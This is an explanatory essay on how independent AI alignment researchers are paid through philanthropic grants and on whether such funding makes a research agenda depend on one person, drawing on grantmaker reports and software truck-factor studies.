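# Grants to individual alignment researchers and research agendas that depend on one person

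## How independent alignment researchers are paid

Alignment research is the attempt to make artificial intelligence do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, adds that AI systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control, and warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations employ alignment researchers, but independent researchers work without such an employer. Many live on individual grants, which are philanthropic money given to one named researcher, usually as a stipend for a few months to a year.

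Much of the field grew up outside universities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit founded in 2000, was working on the subject years before the University of California, Berkeley, opened its Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and much of the discussion took place on web forums such as LessWrong. The subject itself was probably one reason, because early alignment researchers studied machines that nobody had built, and so had few experiments to run and few journals or grant panels able to judge their answers. There was also very little money. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017 to AI safety, a wider field that includes policy and security, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

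### What a grant covers

The best-documented source of individual grants is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants out of pooled donations from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources.

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on the sixteen months up to that date, explains how its managers set stipends. They usually started from 70% of what the person would earn in industry, using an estimated salary for similar work in the place where the grantee would live. The manager then compared this figure with the sum the applicant had asked for. If the two were close, the fund paid the sum requested. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the sum, and was more willing to lower it than to raise it.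 The managers wanted stipends high enough that good researchers would not all leave for industry, and low enough to put off people looking for easy money.

The grantee has to use this stipend to pay for things an employer would normally provide, because the LTFF offered no health insurance, office space or operations support. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, estimated that self-employed people need 20 to 40% more than employees to make up for insurance, payroll taxes and administration. A researcher who could earn $100,000 in an industry job would get a stipend of $70,000, but would need $120,000 to $140,000 to be as well off as in that job. Unless the fund adds something for self-employment, the stipend is therefore 50 to 58% of the equivalent pay rather than 70%.

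Stipends sometimes come with money for computing power, or compute. In the fund's next report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list a grant with $10,000 for compute on top of a $35,000 stipend, and another of $1,500 solely to rent processors for a single paper. Sums of this size pay for experiments on small or openly available models, but not for access to the internals of a company's newest system. OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that independent researchers often find it hard to do work that needs such access.

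A grant also doesn't provide colleagues. Some grantees found people to work with, and the LTFF paid for people to join a professor's group for six months or to keep working with a mentor they had met on a training programme. Others worked alone. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the fund, thought that working in an organisation was generally more productive than independent research, and told one applicant to apply for jobs at safety organisations as well. He supported the applicant's stipend partly because those jobs were so hard to get. Some charities will receive and administer a grant for a person who has no legal entity of their own, so a grantee can also have a host organisation without having an employer.

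### Who decides, and for how long

Very few people make these decisions. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he spent only twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The LTFF's managers mostly had other jobs. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by the fund's former chair Asya Bergal, reports that they usually committed three to ten hours a week and that turnover was high.

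One manager investigated each application, often with references from people who knew the applicant's work. Managers could vote on a grant when they disagreed, and the fund leaned towards paying when one manager was very keen and the rest were neutral. The theory was that one person's strong enthusiasm picks out the occasional great success better than mild approval from everybody. A manager could be keener on the researcher than on the plan. Habryka mostly disagreed with one man's choice of direction, but recommended a year's stipend for him because his work within it had been good.

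A stipend of this kind ends on a fixed date, and a researcher who wants to continue applies for another. Zhang and colleagues describe one researcher who received $40,000 every six months for two years. The fund might change its standards between requests, so good work under one grant did not guarantee the next. The median wait for an answer was 29 days in 2022 and early 2023. A researcher on six-month stipends who hoped to avoid a gap between grants therefore had to apply with at most about five months of work to show.

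### The main funders

From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000. From May 2023 to March 2024, it paid out 141 worth $5.36 million, an average of about $38,000. Both totals include some grants to organisations and some for work on other subjects, such as biosecurity, so the average for alignment researchers alone may differ. *A qualitative case for LTFF* estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work. At that rate, the average grant paid for about four and a half months of work.

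The size of a grant barely changed between the two periods, but the chance of getting one roughly halved. The LTFF accepted 37.4% of all applications in the first period and 19.3% in the second. Excluding desk rejections, which are applications that managers turned down at a first look, it accepted 50.0% and 23.7%. Applications had been rising since 2021, and the fund raised its bar for funding when money was short at the end of 2022 and again in 2023.

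The LTFF was much smaller by 2025, when it made 20 grants worth $1.2 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). For 2026, the fund's public database lists 13 grants worth $0.69 million, but a payout chart from EA Funds shows 18 worth $1.52 million. The LTFF closed on 11 August 2026, the date EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives for the launch of its successor. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants over the LTFF's life, totalling just under $35 million.

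In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund gives several reasons for closing it. Other funders had arrived since 2017, and the managers had other work that they thought more valuable. He also says that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally complex, such as grants to individuals, and that these complex grants took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the parent charity to risk. This is one person's account, but it suggests that paying individuals is awkward for a charity even when it has the money and likes the applicant.

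The replacement, described in EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, still takes applications from individuals and typically pays $10,000 to $150,000. Its main aim now is to get organisations started, because EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of courses and fellowships for developing people but too few organisations to employ them. By 1 November 2026 the fund had published no grants.

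Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder in AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund counts about $409 million in AI safety grants from it in 2025, and its grants have ranged from $12,000 to $160 million, the largest going to the AI safety organisation Resolution. Coefficient Giving finds most grantees through its own research, without waiting for applications. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people moving into the field to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BlueDot had by then become a large grantmaker by number of grants. It had made 1,276 by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them that year, for a total of $9.15 million.

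The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 and mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. A panel of part-time evaluators ranks the applications, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator's rankings. In 2025 the fund made 88 grants worth about $34 million through this process. In the main round of 2026 it made 115 grants worth $63 million, nearly all to different organisations. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026 and uses much the same method, accepts applications from individuals and expects to give away about $45 million in its first round.

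Manifund, founded in 2023, is a website where people post proposals publicly and anyone can fund them. It also gives specialists, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 or more to spend as they see fit, typically in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. From January to October 2026, about 167 projects received $7.05 million through the site.

### How a university group is paid

In a university research group, by contrast, an academic called the principal investigator leads the group and holds its grants. The university usually pays most or all of this person's salary, in return for teaching as well as research. Doctoral students join for three to six years and learn to do research by doing it under supervision. Postdocs, who already have their doctorates, work on contracts of perhaps one to three years. Grants from public research councils commonly last three to five years and pay for students, postdocs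 and equipment. The funder also pays overheads, a charge for buildings, administration and other shared resources that the university provides.

This arrangement mostly protects the principal investigator, who normally keeps a job when a grant ends, while a postdoc may well lose theirs. Unlike an individual grant, it supports several people at different stages who work on related problems at the same time. The funding also covers longer periods, and an employer handles their tax and insurance.

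The two ways of paying for research overlap. Some LTFF grants covered doctoral students' fees or living costs, and philanthropic money also goes to university groups. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research, for projects lasting six months to two years. Applicants could request salaries for themselves and their collaborators, and new academics could request a package to set up a laboratory. Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million, so the smallest would have exceeded the average LTFF grant.

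### Individual grants beside the larger programmes

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and made an initial 60 awards from a £27 million fund. The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford, who have established careers outside alignment. The Institute first announced another round for the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

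OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million of the total, calls this funding for independent research, meaning research outside the leading AI companies. Most of the recipients would not be independent in the sense of having no employer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires applicants to be affiliated with a university, research body, non-profit or suitable company. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* mentions "independent researcher" as a possible status, so perhaps unaffiliated applicants were not entirely excluded. According to *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the money goes to the host organisation, not the researcher, and covers all eligible costs, from £50,000 to £1 million a project.

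Even a programme this large does not fit a university group perfectly. It recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, which is shorter than a doctorate. Applicants asked the Institute how they could recruit anyone when projects had to start within two weeks of the funding decision, and whether they should budget for postdocs at all.

The table compares the funders, using figures from Bergal and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Manifund and the UK AI Security Institute. Each average is the total divided by the number of grants.

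| Funder and period | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16M | $37,000 |
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36M | $38,000 |
| LTFF, 2025 | 20 | $1.2M | $60,000 |
| BlueDot Impact, up to 1 November 2026 | 1,276 | $9.15M | $7,200 |
| Manifund, January to October 2026 | about 167 | $7.05M | $42,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 88 | $34.3M | $390,000 |
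| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2025 | 232 | $409M | $1.8M |
| Alignment Project, first awards | 60 | £27M | £450,000 |

A few very large grants raise some of these averages. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which covers an earlier period, puts the average Open Philanthropy AI safety grant at $1.67 million and the median at about $257,000.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI safety money, or of AI safety grants, that goes to individuals. The share is hard to work out because some individuals receive their grants through host organisations and some ask for anonymity. A rough estimate for 2025 is a little over 1% of the money. The funders for which Manifund gives a total donated about $566 million between them, with some double counting, and about $7 million of that came from the LTFF and Manifund, the two that specialise in small grants. The true share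 could be higher or lower, because not all of that $7 million went to individuals and the estimate leaves out some career changes that Coefficient paid for. It could be large only if a great deal of giving to individuals went unrecorded.

In 2026, BlueDot alone has made more than five times as many grants as Coefficient made in 2025. But its grants average $7,200, which pays for about a month of one person's work at the LTFF's rates. Most of them can help somebody enter the field or finish a small project, but very few could support a researcher for the years it takes to develop a research agenda, meaning a set of linked problems with a reason for working on them and a view of what would count as progress.

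Some alignment agendas developed through a series of individual grants. This kind of funding may tie an agenda to one person, so that the work stops when that person moves on. But the work could also stop because of something that tends to accompany such grants, such as the difficulty of the subject or the kind of person who chooses to work alone.

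## What it means for an agenda to depend on one person

An agenda is person-bound if work on it would stop, or shrink to commentary, once one particular person left. That person is usually the originator, who first set out the agenda. An agenda fails the removal test, and is therefore person-bound, if nobody would be setting and pursuing new problems in the agenda a year after the originator stopped.

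An agenda depends on one person unless it has at least one continuer, someone else who sets and pursues new problems without the originator's direction. A collaborator who spends the year finishing the originator's list of problems doesn't qualify, because the work will end when the list does. Neither does a critic who writes about which problems should come next but never works on them. Nobody can be certain whether an agenda has a continuer while the originator is still working, so any judgement made during that time is a forecast.

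A person's name on an agenda is weak evidence that the agenda depends on them. Mathematicians were still working on the problems David Hilbert listed in 1900 long after he died in 1943. The number of researchers is also a poor guide. An agenda with twenty researchers might not survive the loss of the person who tells the others what to work on, while one with two could survive the loss of either if each chooses their own problems. An unpopular agenda doesn't necessarily depend on one person either, since three people might carry on with it even if most of the field thinks it hopeless.

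If only one organisation works on an agenda, it can replace a researcher who leaves, but everyone may stop at once if its managers lose interest. An agenda at a small institute built around its founder's ideas may be vulnerable both to the founder leaving and to managers losing interest.

### Hard cases

An agenda that only its originator develops depends on that person even if a hundred papers cite it, because most citations only acknowledge earlier work. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, labelled 465 citations between computational linguistics papers and found that only 14.6% used or extended the cited work. Using a method is also different from developing it, and Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues counted the two separately in the same field in *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames*. Only 73 of their 1,969 citations, or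 3.7%, continued the cited work, even though they had sought out extra examples of the rarer types. If alignment research is similar, a hundred citations might include three or four continuations, and the originator may have written some of those.

A team of ten in which one person chooses every problem is harder to classify. It has no continuers today, but the other nine people have the skills to carry on. The agenda is person-bound if they would finish the remaining problems and then leave, but not if one of them would start choosing new problems, even if the choices were worse than the original person's. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in software, where a senior engineer writes hardly any code but steers the team through discussions and reviews. Anyone who looked only at who wrote the code could conclude that this engineer was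 dispensable.

Some agendas have a complete written record but nobody working on them. Whether a newcomer could revive such a dormant agenda from the record is an open question. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that reviving a computer program this way is strictly impossible. He thought the main product of programming was the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the world, which he called their theory. In his view, a program dies when the team that holds this theory breaks up, even if computers still run it, and newcomers can acquire the theory only by working closely with people who already have it. This is probably too strong for research, since researchers write papers partly to explain their reasons. But Naur also warned that a revived theory may differ from the original, and people who revive an agenda from its papers could likewise end up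 with a different one.

An agenda's parts may also survive under other names. The agenda continues if people are still working on the same problems for the same reasons, but not if they have only borrowed a technique for some other purpose. Many cases fall in between. After OpenAI broke up a team that was trying to build an automated alignment researcher, commenters on *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* disagreed about whether the team's agenda had continued. One saw a meaningful overlap with work under a different name, while another had seen no new work towards the team's stated goal.

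### The truck factor

Software engineers measure this kind of risk with the truck factor, or bus factor, which is the smallest number of developers whose loss would stall a project. The name comes from the possibility that a truck might hit them. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry back to at least 1994, when a user of the programming language Python posted an imaginary death notice for its creator, Guido van Rossum, on the project's mailing list. The user had just come from a meeting where the main objection to Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

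Avelino and colleagues compute the truck factor from the record of who changed each file of code. Each developer gets a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and A is the number everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

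Suppose Ann creates a file and changes it 10 times, and Bob changes it 20 times. Ann scores 5.05 and Bob 5.80. Ann's score is 87% of Bob's, so both are authors. Bob would have to make 26 changes in total before Ann stopped counting as an author, because the formula gives so much weight to whoever came first. When Avelino and colleagues showed their results to developers, some complained that the formula still credited founders who had moved on.

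In the last step, the program simulates removing developers one at a time, starting with the one who is an author of the most files, then the next, until the remaining authors cover less than half of the files. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

Of the 133 popular projects that Avelino and colleagues examined, 34% had a truck factor of one and another 31% had a truck factor of two. The highest figure was 57, for the Linux operating system. The results depend heavily on which files count. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 with its thousands of installation recipes included and 2 without them. Among the projects whose developers gave a clear answer, 84% at least partly agreed that the method had found their main developers, but only 53% at least partly agreed that losing them would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed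 thought somebody else would take over.

### What happened to projects that lost their main developers

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) found that 315 (16%) of 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had at some point lost all their main developers. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered by attracting at least one new main developer, and in 86% of the recoveries one person was enough. When the team surveyed the developers who took over, the most common motive, given by 53%, was that they used the software themselves. Research agendas have readers, but probably fewer people whose own work would suffer if nobody maintained the agenda.

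Smaller projects did worse. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. The difference in popularity may not explain the whole gap between 16% and 90%. The 2019 study counted a developer as gone only if somebody else was still changing the code at least a year later, so it would miss a project where all work stopped when the main developer left. That omission matters a great deal when comparing these projects with research agendas that depend on one person.

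Neither figure measures the harm the departures did. As Jabrayilzade and colleagues point out, some projects may have stopped because nobody needed them any more. A research agenda can likewise end because its problems have been solved or have turned out to be hopeless, in which case the originator's departure doesn't matter.

The 2019 study also offers some support for waiting a year in the removal test. A six-month limit would have wrongly counted 41% of main developers as gone at some point, since they later came back, compared with 18% for a one-year limit. But 36% of the recoveries came more than a year after the loss, so the removal test will sometimes classify an agenda as dependent on one person when somebody else would eventually have picked it up.

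### Measuring dependence in research

The same approach can work for research if problems take the place of files. The simplest measure is the originator's share of the papers and posts on the agenda. Others are the amount of work published without the originator, the number of people continuing the agenda, and a truck factor based on who has done substantial work on each problem. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) defines "files at risk" as those that at most one active developer knows. The equivalent measure for research would be the number of open problems that at most one active researcher knows.

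A hypothetical agenda has 12 open problems. Its originator, Dana, wrote or co-wrote 30 of the 40 papers and posts published on it in the past two years. Eli wrote seven of the others, on two problems Dana had assigned him. Farah wrote the remaining three, on a problem she had posed herself.

Dana's share is 75%, and Farah is the only continuer. For the truck factor, suppose Dana has done substantial work on nine of the 12 problems, Eli on four, including two he shares with Dana, and Farah on one. Without Dana, the other two cover five problems, which is less than half, so the truck factor is one. Ten of the problems are known to only one person.

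In a different arrangement, Dana leads nine researchers and chooses every problem, but contributes to only four of the 40 papers, too little to count as substantial work on any problem. The nine researchers form three teams of three, and everyone in a team knows the same four problems. The group would have to lose two whole teams before the remaining researchers covered less than half of the problems, so the truck factor is six, and Dana isn't one of the six.

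| Measure | Dana writes most of the work | Dana only chooses the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Originator's share of papers and posts | 75% | 10% |
| Papers and posts without the originator | 10 | 36 |
| Truck factor | 1 | 6 |
| Problems that only one person knows | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Continuers | 1 | 0 |

The second arrangement looks much safer on the authorship measures but less safe on the number of continuers. If Dana left the first agenda, it would shrink badly but still pass the removal test as long as Farah carried on. If she left the second, nobody who remained would ever have chosen a problem, though one of the nine might take over that role. In 52% of the software projects that recovered, all the new main developers had contributed before the loss. Counting continuers is the most direct of these measures, but it leaves out people who would become continuers only if they had to.

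Real publication records can disagree in a similar way. *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data* (van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2019) compared four researchers with their former doctoral supervisors. It grouped papers into topics by the references they had in common, then calculated what share of each researcher's papers, and of their topics, did not involve a supervisor. One researcher had written 25% of their papers without either supervisor but had no topics of their own, because the supervisors had been working on all of them for years. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but the case is a reason to check what Eli's seven papers are about before treating them as a sign that the agenda could outlast Dana. The topic measure can also mislead, since a researcher who shares no topics with the originator may have left the agenda.

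A single number for a whole agenda can also hide weak spots. *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis* (2024) tracked two scientific software projects and warns that the trend for a whole project can poorly reflect the risk in its parts. For example, an agenda might have five people who can do its experiments but only one who understands the theory behind them.

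### What these measures miss

The most serious omission from an agenda's papers is the researcher's judgement about which problems matter. Naur describes a team that set out to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The team had the full program text, extensive design notes and access to the original group, but it repeatedly proposed additions that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The original group spotted the problems at once and suggested simple alternatives that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without the original group's help, and about ten years on, the structure was still visible but no longer effective. A researcher who takes over an agenda from its papers could make the same kind of mistake by choosing problems that look like the originator's but don't serve the same purpose.

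Better records capture only a little more of this. Jabrayilzade and colleagues added code reviews and meetings to the usual record of code changes, and tested the new method on 13 projects at the software company JetBrains. It matched the engineers' own estimates only slightly better than the older method did. The equivalent for research would be counting acknowledgements and comments on drafts. That might reveal someone like Dana in the second arrangement, but it wouldn't show whether anyone else had learned to choose problems as she does.

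AI makes authorship an even weaker sign of understanding. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) recalculated the truck factors of 24 projects under five scenarios for AI use. The truck factor fell in 86 of the 120 cases, typically by two developers. In *The Substrate Collapse*, Wheeler (2026) argues that no adjustment can fix such measures, because a developer may now put their name to code without understanding any of it. Wheeler presents no new data, and the argument concerns software, but a newcomer can also publish an AI-drafted paper on someone else's agenda. Counting such papers would exaggerate how many people could continue the agenda.

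What happens while the originator is away may be better evidence of dependence than any of these counts. Nine of the 12 engineers whom Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed had worked on projects where a crucial part relied on too few people and could stall when those people were ill or on holiday. An agenda would probably pass the removal test if its originator went away for three months and returned to find that collaborators had posed good problems of their own rather than waited for instructions.

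## How paying one person could tie an agenda to that person

The argument that individual grants cause this dependence has five premises:

1. The funder judges the person more than the problem.
2. The budget covers one stipend, so nobody else learns the work.
3. The grant lasts six to twelve months, which is too short to hire or supervise anyone.
4. Results appear as forum posts, which leave much unwritten and earn outsiders little academic credit for building on them.
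5. No institution holds the problem, the data or the post when the person leaves.

An agenda can outlast its originator if just one other person continues it, whether someone the originator trained, a stranger who read the work, or a replacement appointed by an institution. Small budgets and short terms make it unlikely that the originator will train anyone, publishing in forum posts may put off outside readers, and without an institution there is nobody to appoint a replacement. A funder who cared mainly about the originator would also have no reason to look for a successor. This argument describes only a tendency, since a successor may appear anyway. It also assumes that the grant causes the lack of successors, when an unusual kind of idea might explain both.

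### Judging the person

Grantmakers look closely at the person applying. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, a forum post about why donors struggled to spend money on the field, says that grantmakers usually look at the applicant's credentials, read their earlier work, and ask outside experts about both the work and the applicant. In a public question session with the Long-Term Future Fund's managers (2020), someone asked what they would do with $1 billion. One manager guessed that they would pick the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future and give each of them at least $10 million.

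It is also easier to judge people one already knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for his new team, made this point about recruitment in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A grant manager who works a few hours a week has the same reason to prefer people they already know.

Public funders of university research put more weight on the research problem. The US National Institutes of Health, which mainly funds medical research, changed how it reviews most project grants in January 2025. Under the new rules (NIH, 2023), reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They do not score the researchers' expertise or the institution's resources, and only say whether these are adequate for the project or what is missing. The aim was to stop a scientist's general reputation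 from having too much influence.

But NIH made this change because people had complained about the role of reputation under the old system, so university funding had a similar problem. The US National Science Foundation still bases awards partly on the knowledge, skills and experience of the people involved, according to NSF's *Request a Change to Your Award*. Small funders also pay attention to the problem. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, from a fund that some of the LTFF's managers set up, lists a clear account of how the work would reduce AI risk as its first criterion, ahead of track record.

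Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with funding for a year or two, made almost the opposite complaint in a comment on *How to turn money into AI safety?*. He argued that funders thought too much in terms of projects, which assumes that somebody will leave their career for a year, finish the project and then go back. In his view, this makes little sense when the skills take a long time to learn and few other projects need them. So funders may choose a grantee for their talent without committing to support that person's career.

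Choosing a recipient by judging the person doesn't by itself make an agenda depend much on that person. The size of the budget matters more. The manager who would have given 20 people $10 million each wanted them to build support around themselves. At the rate in *A qualitative case for LTFF*, $10 million would pay for about 100 person-years of work, more than enough to train several people who could continue the agenda.

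### Paying one stipend

A typical LTFF grant paid for a few months of one person's time and left nothing for an assistant. A grantee could still teach somebody for free, but Shimi thought doing so hurt the grantee's prospects. He had never seen a funder or employer choose somebody for mentoring, writing textbooks or other field-building over a candidate with better research. Such work also left grantees with less research to show in their next application. Shimi did some mentoring anyway, but he never kept up his larger projects because he thought they would ruin his chances of staying in alignment research. This is only one person's account, though anyone who needs a new grant every year faces the same trade-off.

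University group leaders supervise students as part of their job, but their groups can also be short of people. Another commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety?*, who worked in an academic safety lab, said the lab had no research engineers and that some projects had been waiting more than a year because there were too few reliable people to do them.

A well-staffed group may not produce people to continue an agenda either. The LTFF gave $200,000 for computing resources for a University of Cambridge group led by the AI researcher David Krueger, according to the ARM Fund's list of its team's past grants. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, the introduction to an interview with him, says he had no alignment agenda as such and tried to help his seven doctoral students pursue their own research. They may have learned more about choosing problems than students who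 follow a supervisor's plan. But when seven people work in their own directions, no single agenda has seven potential successors.

The main weakness of this premise is that a second person can have their own grant. MATS is a mentor programme in which newcomers spend weeks or months doing research under an experienced researcher. *A qualitative case for LTFF* reports that usually more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort applied to the fund, many with competitive applications. If the fund paid both an originator and someone they had mentored, two individual grants would support the same agenda. A budget for one stipend therefore shows only that this grant doesn't train anyone. Finding out whether an agenda has other researchers requires looking at all the grants that support it.

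### Short terms

A researcher on six-month stipends would need six in a row to supervise a student through a three-year doctorate. Even with a 90% chance of success at each of the five renewals, the researcher would have only a 59% chance of staying funded throughout, which would make it hard to recruit a good student.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers expected not to renew most grants. Many were for one-off projects or for people changing careers. The bar for a renewal also tended to be higher than for a first grant, because the fund was willing to try projects that would probably fail but didn't want to keep paying for the ones that did.

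Adam Gleave, one of the managers, thought it was hard to do great work independently, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. He saw a stipend partly as a bridge to employment, since it gave a promising but risky candidate time to build a portfolio. If a grant works this way, the funder has succeeded when the researcher leaves for a job, even if the new employer wants them to work on something else. Other managers worried more about bad incentives in established organisations and were more willing to fund independent work.

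Shimi believed newcomers probably needed at least a year of study before they could do a project well. By the end of a second year, they might have lost almost all chance of returning to their previous career. He didn't know whether anybody could get funding every year for ten years, and thought trying would be very stressful.

University groups usually have longer grants and more room for delay at the end. NIH's *8.1.2 Prior Approval Requirements* lets an institution extend a project once, by up to 12 months, without asking first. The institution gets no extra money, but the extension can last as long as an entire grant to an individual researcher.

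Grants to individuals don't have to be short, however. A funder could give one person a five-year grant. The LTFF renewed some grants, including one to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It also gave Noemi Dreksler $231,608 over two years for surveys about AI, although she was at a research organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Alignment Project pays host organisations but still recommends projects of only 6 to 24 months.

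A short stipend can also come before something more permanent. The ARM Fund's list includes nine months of support for Marius Hobbhahn's independent research, and he went on to lead Apollo Research, an AI safety non-profit with staff. The stipend may not have been the reason, but starting with a grant too short to hire anyone didn't prevent it.

### Publishing on forums

Many alignment researchers publish mainly, or at least first, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, in large part because it is faster. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that this is like three years in the rest of the world. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that somebody who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might feel there was no time to write papers.

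In *Publish or perish* (2023), Krueger describes urging alignment researchers outside academia to write up their work for machine learning conferences. They replied that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first reply matters most for continuity, because researchers in that position have little reason to write for a stranger who might take over their work.

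Krueger also suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing creates a moat around a person's research. Anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to the researcher, who becomes a gatekeeper and needn't worry about more skilled people making the work obsolete. He wasn't accusing anyone of wanting this. If he is right, an agenda's originator could make it depend on them without intending to.

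Some evidence suggests that forum posts leave a lot out. One commenter on *Publish or perish* had helped turn two pieces of forum work into papers. Both needed major rewriting and expansion, which the commenter thought was clearly worth the effort. But academic papers would only partly solve the problem, because even a full written record can fail to pass on the judgement behind it, as Naur found with the team that inherited a compiler.

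Academic credit may be a bigger obstacle. A doctoral student or young lecturer needs publications that a university will count. A commenter on *Publish or perish* thought that people who posted their ideas only on LessWrong would certainly get fewer citations and less recognition. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the organisers of a new alignment journal, reports that forum feedback is very uneven and that only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert review. Universities treat this feedback as informal, so experts generally get no reward for giving it. An academic who wanted to build on a forum post might also have to persuade reviewers that it was a respectable starting point, which would be a reason to choose another topic.

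Other replies to Krueger argued that the forums are more open than journals. One reader pointed out that anybody can follow a link to a post, while many journals charge for access and use more cryptic prose. A former neuroscientist preferred the comments on LessWrong to peer review because they came sooner and everyone could read them. This objection is serious because a stranger who can read the criticisms of an idea and the originator's answers may be better able to continue the work than somebody who has only a polished paper.

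Both sides are probably right, but about different readers. Publishing on forums makes it easier for people already in the alignment community to join an agenda, and harder for academics who need credit from their departments. If so, an agenda published on forums can still find people to continue it, but many of them will depend on the same kind of short grants as its originator.

The contrast with universities is also weaker than it looks, because most machine learning academics now put their papers online before peer review. Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of the conference. Publishing on forums isn't limited to people on individual grants either. Krueger was complaining about the whole non-academic community, in which he included organisations such as Redwood Research. He thought that funders should make their money conditional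 on work that outsiders can read and assess. A funder could require this of an individual as easily as of an organisation.

The new Alignment Journal could help outsiders get credit. In *An Alignment Journal*, its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, promise citations, permanent records, stable indexing, and paid, named reviewers. They plan to start with theoretical and conceptual work that machine learning conferences serve badly. They also want reviewers to write a short guide to each accepted paper, explaining who should read it and its limitations. Someone who wants to continue the work might learn from the guide some of what they would otherwise have to ask the author. The editors expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. By then or soon after, the journal had a software lead, a head of operations and a parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence.

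### When the person leaves

When an individual grantee stops working, the grant usually can't support the agenda any further. Nobody has a duty to find a replacement, and the notes, code and data stay wherever the grantee kept them.

The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Principal Investigator & Award Transfers* explains that the university itself receives all grants, and decides case by case whether to keep, transfer or end one when the principal investigator moves. NIH rules require an institution to ask for approval if the principal investigator withdraws, is away for three months or more, or cuts their time on the project by at least a quarter. The institution can propose a replacement. Under the same rules, "A grant to an individual may not be transferred."

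But these procedures allow a university to keep a project going without requiring it to. When an investigator leaves, the options NSF lists include appointing a substitute, ending the award, and moving it to the investigator's new institution. NIH normally permits such a move only if equipment and other lasting benefits of the grant can go too, so the old university may lose both the project and the equipment. If it wants to appoint a substitute instead, it needs a strong scientific justification, and NIH can suspend or end the grant if it finds the candidate unsuitable. A university can therefore replace an investigator who leaves, but the money will often follow that person instead.

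Independent researchers can also use a host organisation. A board member of one host, IGDORE, explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's question session that it could administer some European grants for independent researchers, and that the Ronin Institute did the same for American ones. Such institutes can also formally employ researchers. But a host whose members work in many unrelated subjects probably has little interest in finding a successor for any one of them, so it can manage a researcher's grant without arranging for anyone to continue the agenda if the researcher leaves.

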